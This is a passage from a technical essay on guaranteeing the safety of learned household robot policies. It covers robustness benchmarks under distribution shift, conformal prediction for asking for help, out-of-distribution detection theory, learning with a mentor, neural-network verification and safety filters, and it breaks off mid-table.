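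Scores in normal conditions were a poor guide to which policy would cope best when conditions changed during the run. FastWAM scored higher than π0.5 in normal conditions (97.8% to 93.3%) but lower when conditions changed (70.1% to 73.8%). Policies did not reliably do better when they looked at the scene more often, although this should help a robot notice such changes. Across five policies, average success was 21.6% when they carried out each planned sequence of movements in full before looking again, 24.1% when they looked again halfway through, and 19.2% when they looked again after an eighth of it.

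The worst results came when the researchers altered the timing of the robot's control, for example by adding a fixed delay, a change unrelated to kitchens. Fifteen of the seventeen policies then succeeded in 5% of runs or fewer. The other two succeeded in 71.7% and 86.7% of runs, so the tasks were still possible.

A policy that handles two shifts separately can also fail when they occur together. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of runs when an object fitted its container differently, and in 92.5% when an object had a new colour. If the two difficulties were independent, it should succeed in about 65% of runs with both, but it succeeded in 12.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats such results as evidence that robustness to single shifts does not imply general robustness. However, this combination may simply make seven of the test's eight tasks nearly impossible, since all five policies tested on it scored between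 9% and 13%, close to one in eight. Another combination provides stronger evidence. π0.5 coped well when a container moved or when the object dropped from the gripper, but succeeded in only 22.9% of runs in which both happened.

All these benchmarks are simulated, and real tests under controlled shifts are rare and small. In *EndoRSI*, Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to steer an endoscope through a 10-millimetre hole in a silicone model. The final policy succeeded in 17 of 21 attempts. Without further training, it succeeded in 13 to 15 of 21 under each of three shifts: with the endoscope's own light switched off, with a 7-millimetre hole beside a distracting object, and with a thinner endoscope. These drops are much smaller than the collapses in simulation, but 21 attempts per condition are too few to show whether the shifts did serious harm or almost none. Thirteen successes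 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 79%, and 17 with one from about 60% to 92%. In a later test on three pig windpipes, the policy succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while an experienced and a novice human operator each succeeded in all 21.

### What success in unfamiliar homes supports

The benchmark results may understate how well robots can perform. Many of the policies learned LIBERO's tasks from demonstrations with one camera position and nearly fixed layouts, and a sensible manufacturer would not train a home robot that way. Policies trained on more varied data do work in unfamiliar homes, as Sunday's garment folding showed, and Black and colleagues' policies generally did better in such homes after training in more locations.

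Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied this trend in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using more than 15,000 runs on real robots. Performance with new objects in new environments improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. The variety of environments and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations, and beyond a certain point more demonstrations in the same environment made little difference. Four people collected enough data in one afternoon for policies on two tasks to succeed about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

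Deliberately varying the training conditions also helps in simulation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave π0.5 extra training on five types of shift, then tested it on other tasks with the same types of shift. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%, and success with an obstacle in the arm's path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%.

These gains are consistent with the transfer bounds, because training in more varied homes brings the training distribution closer to the conditions in customers' homes and leaves out fewer kinds of kitchen. The gains are also good evidence that policies can do more than repeat what they have memorised. If the test homes are a random sample of the homes the manufacturer wants to serve, the test results also support a bound on the failure rate in those homes, by the same calculation as for any other test.

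The trend does not bound the failure rate. Suppose failures fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training homes, from 20% with 100 homes to 10% with 400. If this continued, the manufacturer would need 40,000 homes to reach 1%. Nothing guarantees it would continue, and a curve fitted to homes in one city does not show what happens in farmhouses. The curve also describes the average failure rate, which can fall steadily even if the robot still tips over every folding table.

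Training in more homes also doesn't add variation in the robot itself. If every machine leaves the factory with its camera at the same angle, data from 40,000 homes will contain no example of a camera knocked out of place. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* included changes to the camera's position in its extra training, but π0.5 still succeeded in only 20.8% of the runs with such changes. The manufacturer can handle this particular shift more cheaply by having the robot check its camera against a known mark before each run, but someone has to anticipate the shift first.

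## Robots that recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help

Checking the camera against a known mark protects only against a shift that somebody has anticipated. A robot that can detect an unfamiliar situation, stop, and ask a person has more general protection. The option to ask changes what a manufacturer can prove. In the earlier case of customers who own only full wine glasses, no learner that must always answer can do well in both possible worlds, but a robot that may decline to answer can avoid mistakes in both by asking about every glass.

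### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, turns almost any measure of strangeness into a rule for when a robot should ask for help. Suppose the manufacturer has 99 *calibration cases*, which are situations that it did not use in training and for which it knows the correct action.

1. It gives each case a score, which is high if the policy gave the correct action a low probability.
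2. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold.
3. In a new situation, the robot lists every action whose score would not exceed the threshold.
4. If the list contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

The correct action is missing from the list only if its score exceeds the threshold, which requires that score to be among the ten largest of all 100. If the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the probability that the correct action is missing is at most 10%.

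This guarantee requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable, but the condition fails if the new case comes from a farmhouse and the 99 others from city flats. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so the guarantee holds even for a poor policy, although the robot will ask for help more often.

The 10% limit applies to the average over new cases, not to each kitchen, so the list may still omit the correct action every time in a dim kitchen. The manufacturer could calibrate separately for dim kitchens, or even for each home, but a 5% limit requires at least 19 calibration cases from each group or home, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999.

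The 10% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 15%.

### A planner that asks which bowl

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model receives a description of the scene and the user's instruction, and proposes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. The score is 1 minus the probability of the correct option.

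Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so every option with a probability of at least 0.2 stays on the list. A user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, both stay on the list, and the robot asks which one the user means.

Ren and colleagues wanted to reuse one calibration set across tasks, so they needed a guarantee that holds for that particular set with 99% confidence. This requires a stricter threshold. To guarantee at most 15% failures with their 400 calibration scenarios, they had to calibrate as if the target were about 11%.

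A plan with several steps creates a feedback problem because each step changes what the robot meets next. Ren and colleagues handle this by treating a whole sequence as one case, much as PAC-Bayes control does. They score each sequence by the step at which the model gave the correct option its lowest probability. If that step passes the threshold, all the others do too, so the robot can apply the same threshold at every step without knowing what comes later.

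In one test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the planner knew. The target success rate was 75%. KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials, which might be too often for a household to find it useful.

The guarantee covers whether the robot chooses a correct step, but not whether it carries that step out successfully. In an office kitchen, the planner produced correct plans in 87% of trials, meeting its 85% target, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person answers truthfully. The calibration does not protect the user if, for example, the vision software lists a burning candle as a vase.

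GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options, whatever they were. KnowNo still reached its target with this model in tests without a robot, by asking for help in 86% of cases.

### Abstention for vision-language-action models

Some controllers use a vision-language-action model to generate several candidate movements, then execute the one that a scoring program ranks highest. If all the candidates are unsafe, the robot executes an unsafe one. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) added the option of executing none of them.

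The researchers used simulated LIBERO tasks and mainly the OpenVLA-OFT model. A movement counted as unsafe if, for example, it pressed harder than skilled demonstrators normally do with the same object. A single limit of 50 newtons for all objects would have classed 92% of the skilled demonstrations with the butter as unsafe. When the robot could not abstain, 8.6% of its chosen movements were unsafe. The researchers trained a small network to predict the risk from the camera images, the task and the proposed movement. They then used conformal calibration to set the highest predicted risk at which the robot may proceed, with a target of at most 5% unsafe movements.

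The results came from many random divisions of the data into training, calibration and test sets:

| Test conditions | Median share of executed movements that were unsafe | Divisions within the 5% limit | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Harder setting of the same tasks | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different group of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
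| More noise than in calibration | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Singh and colleagues report that the limit held under four shifts, but one of these appears to be the case with no shift. In the other three, about a fifth of the divisions exceeded 5%.

The "noise" in the last row is the size of the random changes the software makes to a movement to produce its candidates. Calibration covered values from 0.02 to 0.20, and the test used 0.25. The unsafe share rose to about what it had been without any abstention. The robot also abstained less often than under normal conditions, even though it needed the protection more.

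The theorem's guarantee seems slightly stronger than what the method achieves. The theorem limits unsafe movements as a share of executed movements, but the calibration formula limits them as a share of *all* decisions. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, a 5% limit across all decisions allows up to 6.4% of executed movements to be unsafe.

With a larger data set and one threshold for all tasks, the limit held for ketchup bottles in only 71% of divisions, a weakness not visible in the averages. When each task had its own threshold, the limit held in at least 93% of divisions for every task, but the share of decisions the robot executed fell from 80% to 74%. Separate thresholds would also address the problem of the dim kitchens, but only if somebody had already identified those kitchens as a group and collected cases from them. All these experiments took place in simulation.

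### Signals of trouble

A simpler approach would be to have the robot ask for help whenever its candidate movements disagree. Singh and colleagues found that this disagreement correlated 0.98 with the amount of noise the software had added and almost not at all with safety. When the candidates came from the model's own randomness instead, the disagreement predicted safety somewhat, but less well than the trained network did.

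*Failure monitors* check for signs of failure during a run. Agia developed one that checks whether a policy's successive plans are consistent with each other, and another that uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. A robot that keeps changing where it plans to grip a plate would trigger the consistency check, and one that steadily polishes an empty table would trigger the progress check. Neither monitor needs recordings of failures, which helps because manufacturers have few.

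Without recordings of failing runs, conformal prediction can limit only false alarms. If the manufacturer sets the alarm threshold at the 90th smallest score from 99 successful runs, at most 10% of later successful runs will trigger it. The monitor could still miss any share of failing runs, because none were used in the calibration.

### Why a policy update voids the calibration

Calibration cases reflect the situations that one policy reaches and the probabilities it assigns there. If that policy is updated, its new runs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. When Singh and colleagues applied a risk predictor trained for OpenVLA-OFT to another model, π0-FAST, the 5% limit held in only 42% of divisions. With calibration for π0-FAST itself, it held in 84%.

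*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) shows that the problem can arise even when the only change is an added safety margin. In its one-dimensional example, $x$ is a cup's distance from the edge of a table and $u$ is the robot's command. The robot's model predicts that the cup moves at velocity $u$, so a positive command should move it away from the edge. The cup actually moves at velocity $-(1+x)u$, in the opposite direction, so the size of the model's error is $(2+x)|u|$.

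The old policy always gives the same negative command, which moves the cup away from the edge, so no calibration run ends in a fall. Engineers measure the model's error in these runs and obtain a conformal bound $r$. They install a controller that should keep the cup on the table as long as the error is at most $r$. At the edge, this controller must give a command of at least $r$. But a command of that size makes the real error at least $2r$ and pushes the cup off the table. A larger margin doesn't help, because the command grows with the margin.

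The remedy in the 2026 work is to update the controller in small stages and collect new calibration runs after each one. Before an update, the researchers calculate how much it could increase the model's error and add this to the margin. For instance, if the error bound under the current controller is 2 centimetres per second and the update can add at most 0.5, the new controller allows for 2.5. Since the possible increase depends on the new margin, they have to solve for a margin large enough to cover both the current bound and the increase. They prove that the probabilistic guarantee carries over from one update to the next.

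This works if engineers can calculate how strongly the robot's path responds to a change in the controller. They probably can't do so for a large network retrained on new demonstrations. The manufacturer of the table-clearing robot would do better to collect a new calibration set with the updated policy before releasing it. A set of 99 cases, as in the first example, would be enough for a 10% limit.

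### Can a robot learn what is unfamiliar?

Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so it doesn't guarantee that a robot will notice a folding table when no training kitchen had one. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any learner can acquire this ability from familiar examples alone. The learner must classify familiar inputs correctly and mark all others as unfamiliar. The task is learnable if more examples bring the learner's performance as close as one likes to that of the best rule in its class, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

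Without restrictions on those combinations, the answer is no. The real wine glasses look identical on camera to the plastic ones from training. The best rule treats the picture as familiar if real glasses are rare among customers, and as unfamiliar if they are common. The training data contain only plastic glasses, so the robot cannot learn from them how common real ones are.

Fang and colleagues proved that the problem can remain even when familiar and unfamiliar objects never look the same, and even for classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which would be enough for ordinary learning. Suppose familiar plates are 10 to 20 or 30 to 40 centimetres wide, and unfamiliar ones are 25. If each rule in the class accepts a single range of widths, it must either accept the unfamiliar plates or reject some familiar ones. The better choice again depends on how common the unfamiliar plates are.

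A richer class of models can separate the plates. Fang and colleagues found that, for fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but the number of possible pictures is enormous, and the theorem does not guarantee that a practical number of examples will be enough.

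Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, considered these results too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. When they relaxed the requirement that a single rate must hold for every case, several of the negative results became positive. But a manufacturer relying on this weaker notion may not know whether its own case needs a thousand examples or a billion, which makes a guarantee difficult.

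### Asking when the data leave the answer open

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, obtained a positive result by changing the question. Their learner doesn't have to decide whether an input is unfamiliar. It has to find out whether the training examples settle the answer. It receives labelled examples from training and unlabelled ones from deployment, and a procedure called Rejectron does the following:

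1. It trains a rule $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. It searches the hypothesis class for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but often disagrees with it on the deployment inputs.
3. It abstains wherever the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

This procedure deals with the mat rule. "Lift dishes" and "lift whatever stands on a mat" lead to the same actions in all 1,000 training kitchens. If pictures from customers' homes include enough candles on mats, the procedure finds that the rules disagree about them, and the robot asks about those candles without having to determine which rule is correct.

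For training distribution $D$ and deployment distribution $D'$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{rej}_{D}+\mathrm{err}_{D'}\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathrm{rej}_D$ is the share of training inputs on which the robot abstains and $\mathrm{err}_{D'}$ is the share of deployment inputs on which it acts and is wrong. It holds for any two distributions, however different. The price in data is high. Apart from constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for a class of VC dimension $d$, compared with $d/n$ when the two distributions are the same. With $d=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is the difference between 10% and 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this slower rate.

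The guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks for help in customers' homes. No fixed limit could hold for every environment, because in a completely new one the robot should ask about everything. The share of customers' inputs that lead to a question is at most $\mathrm{rej}_D$, the share in training, plus the total variation distance between the training and customer distributions. If 5% of training inputs lead to a question and the distance is 0.2, the robot asks about at most 25% of customers' inputs.

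*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) instead counts each request for help as a loss. If a request counts a tenth as much as a mistake, and an adversary replaces 5% of the test inputs with any others, the guaranteed upper bound on the loss rises by at most half a percentage point.

Three assumptions limit what a manufacturer can do with this. The correct answer for each input must stay the same, which excludes the real wine glasses. The manufacturer must have pictures from customers' homes before the robot acts there. The class must also contain the correct rule, because if the best rule in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs in both settings, no learner can guarantee a combined rate of errors and questions much below 10%.

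The procedure by itself also doesn't suit a very large network. If a class of rules can fit random labels, then for almost any new picture it contains a rule that fits all the training data but disagrees with $h$ on that picture, so the robot would ask about almost everything it had not seen before. In Goldwasser and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on lower-case letters rejected mostly capitals and adversarial inputs, but the test was small and controlled.

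### Learning after deployment

A robot can also keep learning from corrections while it works. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes the *mistake-bound* model as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary chooses each input, and the learner finds out after each answer whether it was right. The model assumes no distribution over inputs, so distribution shift cannot invalidate a guarantee proved in this model.

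Suppose one of 1,024 candidate rules is correct. A robot using the *halving algorithm* gives the answer that most of the remaining rules support, then deletes every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so after ten mistakes only the correct one is left. The robot therefore makes at most ten mistakes in any sequence of kitchens.

The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that designers should therefore assume they will come at the worst time. He adds that the bound requires continued feedback. A robot that trains for a month and then stops learning has no such bound, because it can repeat the same error indefinitely. If people check only 1% of decisions, chosen at random, each mistake counted in the theorem corresponds to about 100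 bad decisions in practice.

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a stricter kind of learner, which must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know" and be told the correct one. Given a finite list of candidate rules, it can answer when all the remaining rules agree and ask when they don't. Each correct answer it receives eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 1,024 rules asks at most 1,023 questions.

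Some problems require that many questions. A household might contain 1,024 objects, one of which, a glued-together vase, the robot must never lift. Each candidate rule forbids lifting a different object. For each new object, all but one of the remaining rules allow lifting it, so the halving algorithm lifts it. Its only mistake is breaking the vase. The learner that asks never breaks the vase, but it may have to ask 1,023 questions first, which would take about eleven months at three a day.

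Whether a robot should risk a mistake or keep asking for help depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. If the forbidden object were a plastic cup, one mistake would clearly be better than eleven months of questions.

### When mistakes cannot be undone

In most theories of learning by trial and error, a learner succeeds if its average *regret* per step, the gap between its results and those of a good policy, falls to zero. A robot that breaks 100 things in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million is so far meeting this standard, since its breakage rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) object that this standard is no use if one of the mistakes is a catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm.

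A robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe for $T$ steps is the product $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$, where $\mu_t$ is its chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. If $\mu_t=0.999$ at every step, the robot has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The robot may ask a *mentor*, who shows it the right action in the current situation. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the robot's.

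Their first result is that, in general, a robot that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. This holds even when similar situations carry similar risks.

The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online sense. A class meets this condition if it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. Even simple classes can have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Rules of the form "slow the arm if a person is nearer than $t$ centimetres" have a VC dimension of only 1, but an adversary can force mistakes forever by choosing distances ever closer to $t$. If the inputs are random enough that nobody can choose them so precisely, a finite VC dimension is enough.

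The theorem also requires what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action was safe for one mug, it must be nearly as safe for a slightly larger mug, and the difference in risk may grow at most in proportion to the difference between the situations. Under these conditions, they give an algorithm with which the robot does not have to try a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. As the number of steps grows, the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the robot asks a question both approach zero.

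*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) covers robots whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The algorithm's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time. Plaut and colleagues suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can do well and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without ever starting over.

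These theorems show that a robot can be cautious and still learn, which was not obvious. However, they describe behaviour over ever longer periods of operation, and are still far from giving a household a safety figure for the next ten years. The robot also becomes only as safe as its mentor, so if the owner carelessly lets it lift full wine glasses, it will keep lifting them.

Asking for help must also be safe. In the 2024 model, the mentor answers before anything else can happen. But a robot that is already tilting a full teapot when it reaches an unfamiliar situation needs a way to wait for the answer without spilling the tea.

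## Proving safety around a learned policy

A robot can stop safely mid-task only if it has a behaviour that works when its policy doesn't. Engineers can add such a behaviour, then try to prove that the whole robot avoids certain kinds of harm whatever the policy has learned. They can also treat the trained policy as a fixed mathematical function and prove properties of its outputs. These proofs don't depend on how well the 1,000 training kitchens represent customers' homes, but they need other assumptions.

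### Verifying the network itself

A test checks one input at a time, whereas *neural-network verification* covers every input in a stated region. Suppose a tiny network sets the speed $v$ of the robot's arm, in metres per second, from the distance $d$ in metres to the nearest person:

$$v=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-0.5)-\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1.5).$$

A *ReLU*, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The manufacturer wants to prove that the arm never exceeds 0.2 m/s when a person's distance $d$ is at most 0.7 metres. At those distances the second ReLU always returns 0. If the first ReLU also returns 0, the arm stands still. Otherwise its speed is $d-0.5$, which is at most 0.2. This proves the property for every distance in the region without testing any of them.

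Once each ReLU in a network is fixed as active or inactive, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But a network with $n$ ReLUs can have up to $2^n$ such cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which $2^n$ is about $10^{90}$. Its solver searches for an input that violates the property being checked. It ignores some of the ReLU rules at first, repairs violations of them as it goes, and splits the problem into cases only when it has to. A violating input gives engineers a concrete fault to fix, and showing that none exists proves the property.

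The 45 networks came from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They received the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and advised the aircraft to turn or to carry on. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never if it is close and on a collision course. These proofs covered the advice, but did not show that the sensors would locate the intruder correctly or that an aircraft following the advice would miss it.

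Katz and colleagues also showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Solvers have improved since 2017, but the aircraft networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are still among the test problems in the field's annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the networks in this year's contest:

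| Network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks that researchers entered, and being listed does not mean that any solver succeeded. Difficulty also depends on the question, which for VGG-16 ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the entire image. Vision-language-action models typically have billions of parameters and use transformers, which the contest includes only in a much reduced form.

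Apart from size, another obstacle is specifying what to prove. For the vision transformers, the question is whether changing every pixel of a photograph by at most 1/255 of the brightness range could change the network's answer. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so a solver could prove that a wrong answer is stable. A manufacturer would prefer a proof that the robot slows down in every picture that contains a person, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels those are.

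The taxiing controller, which steers an aircraft using camera images, offers a partial solution to this problem. The version in the contest includes a second network that generates those images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A solver can then check whole ranges of positions and headings. However, the proof applies only to images the generator can produce, and the generator was also learned from examples.

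A correct proof may not match the installed program exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software. A manufacturer can allow for this by proving that outputs stay within a slightly stricter limit than necessary.

### Filtering the policy's actions

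A safety filter avoids most of these difficulties because its proof does not depend on what the policy network computes. Suppose the table-clearing robot drives towards a person at its top speed of 1 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, and 0.1 seconds pass before they take effect. This delay includes the wait for the filter's next check. The robot needs

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}=1\times0.1+\frac{1^2}{2\times2}=0.10+0.25=0.35\text{ metres}$$

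to stop, where $v$ is its speed, $\tau$ the delay and $a$ the braking rate. If the filter always brakes in time to leave those 35 centimetres, the robot can't drive into a stationary person, whatever the policy proposes. The policy could be badly trained or even choose its movements at random.

The robot's *safe set* is the set of states from which it can still stop before a collision. Checking only whether the next movement causes a collision is not enough. For example, when the robot is moving at 1 m/s towards a person 20 centimetres away, it hasn't touched them yet, but no available action prevents contact.

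*Reachability analysis* extends the braking calculation to more complicated movements. Engineers calculate every position the robot could occupy while following a plan, allowing for deviations from it. The filter accepts the plan only if none of those positions overlaps an obstacle. In one method that Wan and colleagues describe, every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop. If no new plan passes the check, the robot completes the last plan that passed and then stays still. The calculation deliberately overestimates the region the robot could occupy, so the filter sometimes rejects safe plans.

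Standing still is not always safe, because a robot that freezes while pouring tea keeps pouring. For this task, each plan would have to end with the teapot upright, and engineers would have to prove that the robot can bring it upright from every state the filter allows.

A *control barrier function* describes the safe set by a number $h(x)$ that is zero or positive when the state $x$ is safe and negative when it is not. The filter limits how quickly this number may fall. In the form used by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a permitted action $u$ must satisfy

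$$\langle\nabla h(x),\hat f(x,u)\rangle+\gamma h(x)\ge\|\nabla h(x)\|\,r.$$

The first term is the rate at which $h$ would change if the engineers' model $\hat f$ of the robot were exact. The constant $\gamma$ determines how fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set, and $r$ is a margin for errors in the model. The filter selects the permitted action nearest to the one the policy proposes.

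Suppose $h=d-0.35$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to a stationary person, and the policy proposes a speed $u$ towards that person. Then $h$ falls at the rate $u$, and the condition becomes $u\le\gamma(d-0.35)-r$. With $\gamma=2$ and no margin, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s from 60 centimetres away. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s and leaves 0.3 m/s unchanged. If the model's speed may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.4 m/s. This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, and the 35 centimetres leave room for the delay and braking.

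The function $h$ is easy to write down when it is a distance. For an arm with many joints, engineers may have to train a neural network to approximate $h$, so the proof again depends on a learned component. Wan and colleagues discuss a 2024 method of this kind by So and others. Its theorem covers the exact function, and the guarantee extends to the network only if someone separately verifies that the network satisfies the barrier condition. The experiments did not include this verification. Such networks can be small, like the certificates in the verification contest, so verifying a small filter is more realistic than verifying the large policy whose actions it checks.

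### What the braking proof assumes

The 0.35-metre calculation is correct, but it describes a particular machine in particular circumstances. If those change and the filter still waits until 0.35 metres to brake, the robot hits the person:

| What changes | Distance needed | Robot's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 m | No contact |
| A heavy load halves the braking rate | 0.60 m | 0.71 m/s |
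| The delay is 0.3 seconds | 0.55 m | 0.89 m/s |
| The sensors place the person 0.1 m too far away | 0.45 m | 0.63 m/s |
| The person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 0.95 m | 0.84 m/s |

Engineers can measure the braking rate and the delay and use the worst values they expect. A moving person is harder to allow for. The robot takes 0.6 seconds to stop, and the person covers 60 centimetres in that time. If the robot drives at only 0.2 m/s, it needs 23 centimetres of clearance from the same walker, so a filter can allow slow work much closer to people. Wan and colleagues describe a simulated arm whose filter permits a movement only if the arm can stop before the person could come within its reach. Even then, the person may walk into the robot after it has stopped.

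The proof also assumes a correct *specification*, the written statement of what must not happen. "The robot does not drive into a person" does not cover a knife that slides off a tray. The filter can itself cause a harm that the specification omits. Braking at 2 m/s² tilts the surface of a cup of tea by more than 11 degrees, so an emergency stop that prevents a collision with a person may spill the tea and scald them. Adding "no spills" to the specification requires a model of the tea, and gentler braking requires more stopping distance.

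### When a learned detector finds the person

The filter needs the positions of people, which in a kitchen will probably come from a neural network that recognises them in camera images. A laser scanner that stops the robot near any object would not need to recognise people, but a robot that clears tables has to approach objects. The proof therefore assumes that the network locates people correctly, and the evidence for that assumption comes from examples.

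Suppose the detector misses a person throughout the robot's approach in one encounter in 1,000. If the proof's other assumptions hold, the robot can hit someone only in those encounters, so the guaranteed limit is one collision per 1,000 encounters. If the policy drives at people in only 1% of encounters, independently of the detector's mistakes, the limit falls to one in 100,000. But a dim kitchen could make both networks fail at once, so without evidence of independence the manufacturer can claim only the limit of one in 1,000.

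By the zero-failure rule, even that claim requires about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, in homes like the customers'. Counting video frames instead would overstate the evidence, because a detector that misses a person half hidden behind a refrigerator door will probably miss them in every frame. Wan and colleagues mention a method that includes a learned vision system's error in a reachability calculation. Its bound holds with high probability, but only close to the training data, and a new kitchen may lie outside that region.

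The induction problem remains, but the manufacturer now has to show only that the detector finds people in new homes, not that everything the policy learned carries over to them. This is easier to test because engineers can run the detector on recorded images without letting the robot near anyone.

### Preventing harm is different from doing the task

The robotics company Guangdong Bifang tested how much difference a filter makes in practice. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a filter with eight fixed checks, including joint limits, forbidden areas and whether the robot could still brake safely after a proposed movement. The filter contains no learned parts, so retraining the policy does not change it. If every proposed movement fails a check, the robot stops, then tries backing up and replanning, and finally calls a person.

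The company ran 600 simulated attempts at LIBERO's long tasks in each configuration:

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Simple check for an immediate collision | 53% | 11% | 14% |
| Full filter | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| Full filter, random choice of movement | 31% | 7% | 22% |
| Full filter, learned choice of movement | 62% | 3% | 9% |

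The full filter prevented most collisions but barely changed how many tasks the robot completed, and it left the robot stuck more often. When movements were chosen at random, the robot still collided less often than it did under the unfiltered policy, though it completed far fewer tasks. The robot completed more tasks when a learned model predicted which of the permitted movements would make progress. The model's predictions can't make the filter accept a movement that fails a check.

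With the filter running, the collision rate was still 4% when the policy proposed the movements and 7% when they were chosen at random. Both rates should have been zero if the filter's model had been complete, so some contacts must have fallen outside the checks or been modelled wrongly, even in a simulator. Zhong and colleagues state that their guarantee means only that every executed movement passed the checks. They say it does not cover, for example, a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, a load that changes the stopping distance, or a person who moves into the robot's path after the check.

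A high success rate does not replace a filter either. Wan and colleagues report that, across the benchmarks that score safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. Safety and success can still support each other during training. When the simulated arm that stops for people was trained with its filter on, collisions no longer cut its practice runs short, and the resulting policy was better.

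### Safe sets from demonstrations

Most filters need a model of the robot and a written rule about what to avoid. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, try to derive a safe set from a policy's demonstrations instead. The set contains the gripper positions and angles from which the camera can see the object the policy needs and the view is familiar to the policy's vision network. Software generates many positions near the demonstrated ones, renders the camera's view from each, and multiplies a visibility score by a familiarity score. During a run, a recovery controller changes the policy's movements as little as possible to keep the gripper inside the set.

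The method clearly helped. The researchers tested two policies, Diffusion Policy and a variant called Crossway. In simulation the robot lifted an object, and in the laboratory a real arm sorted sweets into a bin. These success rates come from sets of 100 simulated or 30 real runs:

| | Diffusion Policy: alone | Diffusion Policy: with recovery | Crossway: alone | Crossway: with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
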